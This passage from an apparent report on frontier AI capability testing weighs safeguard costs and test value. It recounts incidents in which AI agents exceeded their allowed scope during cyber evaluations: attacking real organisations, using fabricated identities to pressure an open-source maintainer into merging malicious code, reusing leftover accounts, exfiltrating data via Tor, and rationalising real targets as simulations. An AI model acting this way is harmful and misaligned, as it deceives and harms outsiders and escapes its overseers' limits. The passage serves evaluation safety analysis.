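The existing safeguards lower the stakes of a mistake. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the versions of its Mythos-class models for general use. The cost-loss rule therefore applies only to what CB-2 safeguards would add. If there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold, adding them is justified when the loss they would prevent in that case is more than ten times their extra cost. For novel weapons that could do pandemic-scale damage, the ratio might well be higher than ten, though it depends on how many attacks the existing filters already stop.

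Outside testing offers little help with the CB-2 question. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, but only for the model's effect on AI research and development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text.

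For AI research, Anthropic also measures its own pace of development and reports no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Anthropic has a strong incentive to get the most out of its own model, so the usual worry about a more determined attacker mostly doesn't apply. But these measurements are weak evidence of what a rival could achieve with stolen weights, or of gains that Anthropic's staff haven't yet learned to extract.

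Anthropic put some of its caution about cyber risks into its safeguards by choosing a wider safety margin for the filters on Fable 5.1, the public version of the Mythos-class configurations, and on Opus 5.5. It describes the Opus 5.5 margin as temporary, and accepts that the Fable 5.1 filters will block some benign or borderline uses. This kind of margin protects against people who get around the filters, but it can't make up for an ability that Anthropic doesn't know to filter for.

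### When the test itself does harm

More elicitation narrows the range of plausible gaps, but in 2026 it also led to attacks on real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

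In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Other agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

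The 8% average understates the hazard for the most capable model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts, and nine of those (about 21%) went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one attempt go wrong out of 35, and the other five models had none out of 44 combined. These are small numbers from one challenge, and the attempts weren't independent, so the rates could be very different elsewhere.

Good elicitation probably makes such behaviour more likely. Evaluators testing the limit of a model's ability give it hard tasks, large budgets, useful tools and no filters. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more rule-breaking solutions. In some attempts, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

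Models tested elsewhere had already reached real systems by accident. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations from an Irregular test environment that should have had no internet access. One model identified its target as real and continued. Another also identified its target as real, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Only the newest model stopped on its own.

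OpenAI had a similar problem with a misconfigured Irregular test. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic flaw in a real website that it treated as part of the exercise.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. This is far below AISI's rate, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The difference suggests that containment greatly reduces the hazard, although a misconfiguration can remove containment without anyone noticing.

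AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring of tests and reassessed its test design, and could now resume most of its evaluation activity. During the pause, a developer that relied on AISI for outside evidence would have had to accept older results or keep a wider safety margin.

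Containment can also widen the elicitation gap. An attacker can download tools and look up documentation, so a model that can't do either during testing may score lower than it would in use. AISI hopes that finer network controls will keep most of the realism. Evaluators can also supply local copies of the tools and build a simulated internet. In simulations that put no real projects at risk, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anything the simulation lacks that attackers have today belongs in A.

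In these incidents, tests meant to measure capabilities also produced evidence about what models will do without permission. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosures.

### How much further testing is worth

The cost-loss rule can also limit how much to spend on testing. Suppose the invented developer faces a 15% chance of being over the threshold, safeguards that cost $1 million, and a ratio of 100. Without more evidence, it should pay for the safeguards. A perfect test would have an 85% chance of showing that they were unnecessary and saving the $1 million, so no test would be worth more than $850,000.

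Real tests are worth less than a perfect one because they leave some doubt. To lower the probability that the model is above the threshold from 15% to 1%, a reassuring result would have to be more than 17 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. Running the whole suite at the criminal group's budget would cost up to $800,000, nearly as much as a perfect test is worth. Continuing 200 failed attempts to 100 million tokens would cost about $14,000, so it could pay for itself even if it had only a small chance of changing the decision.

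The developer should subtract the expected harm to outsiders from the value of the test. If each attempt on the open internet had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage, 1,000 attempts would do that much damage on average, which is more than even a perfect test could save. The developer would then do better to apply the safeguards and run only a contained test, if one is available.
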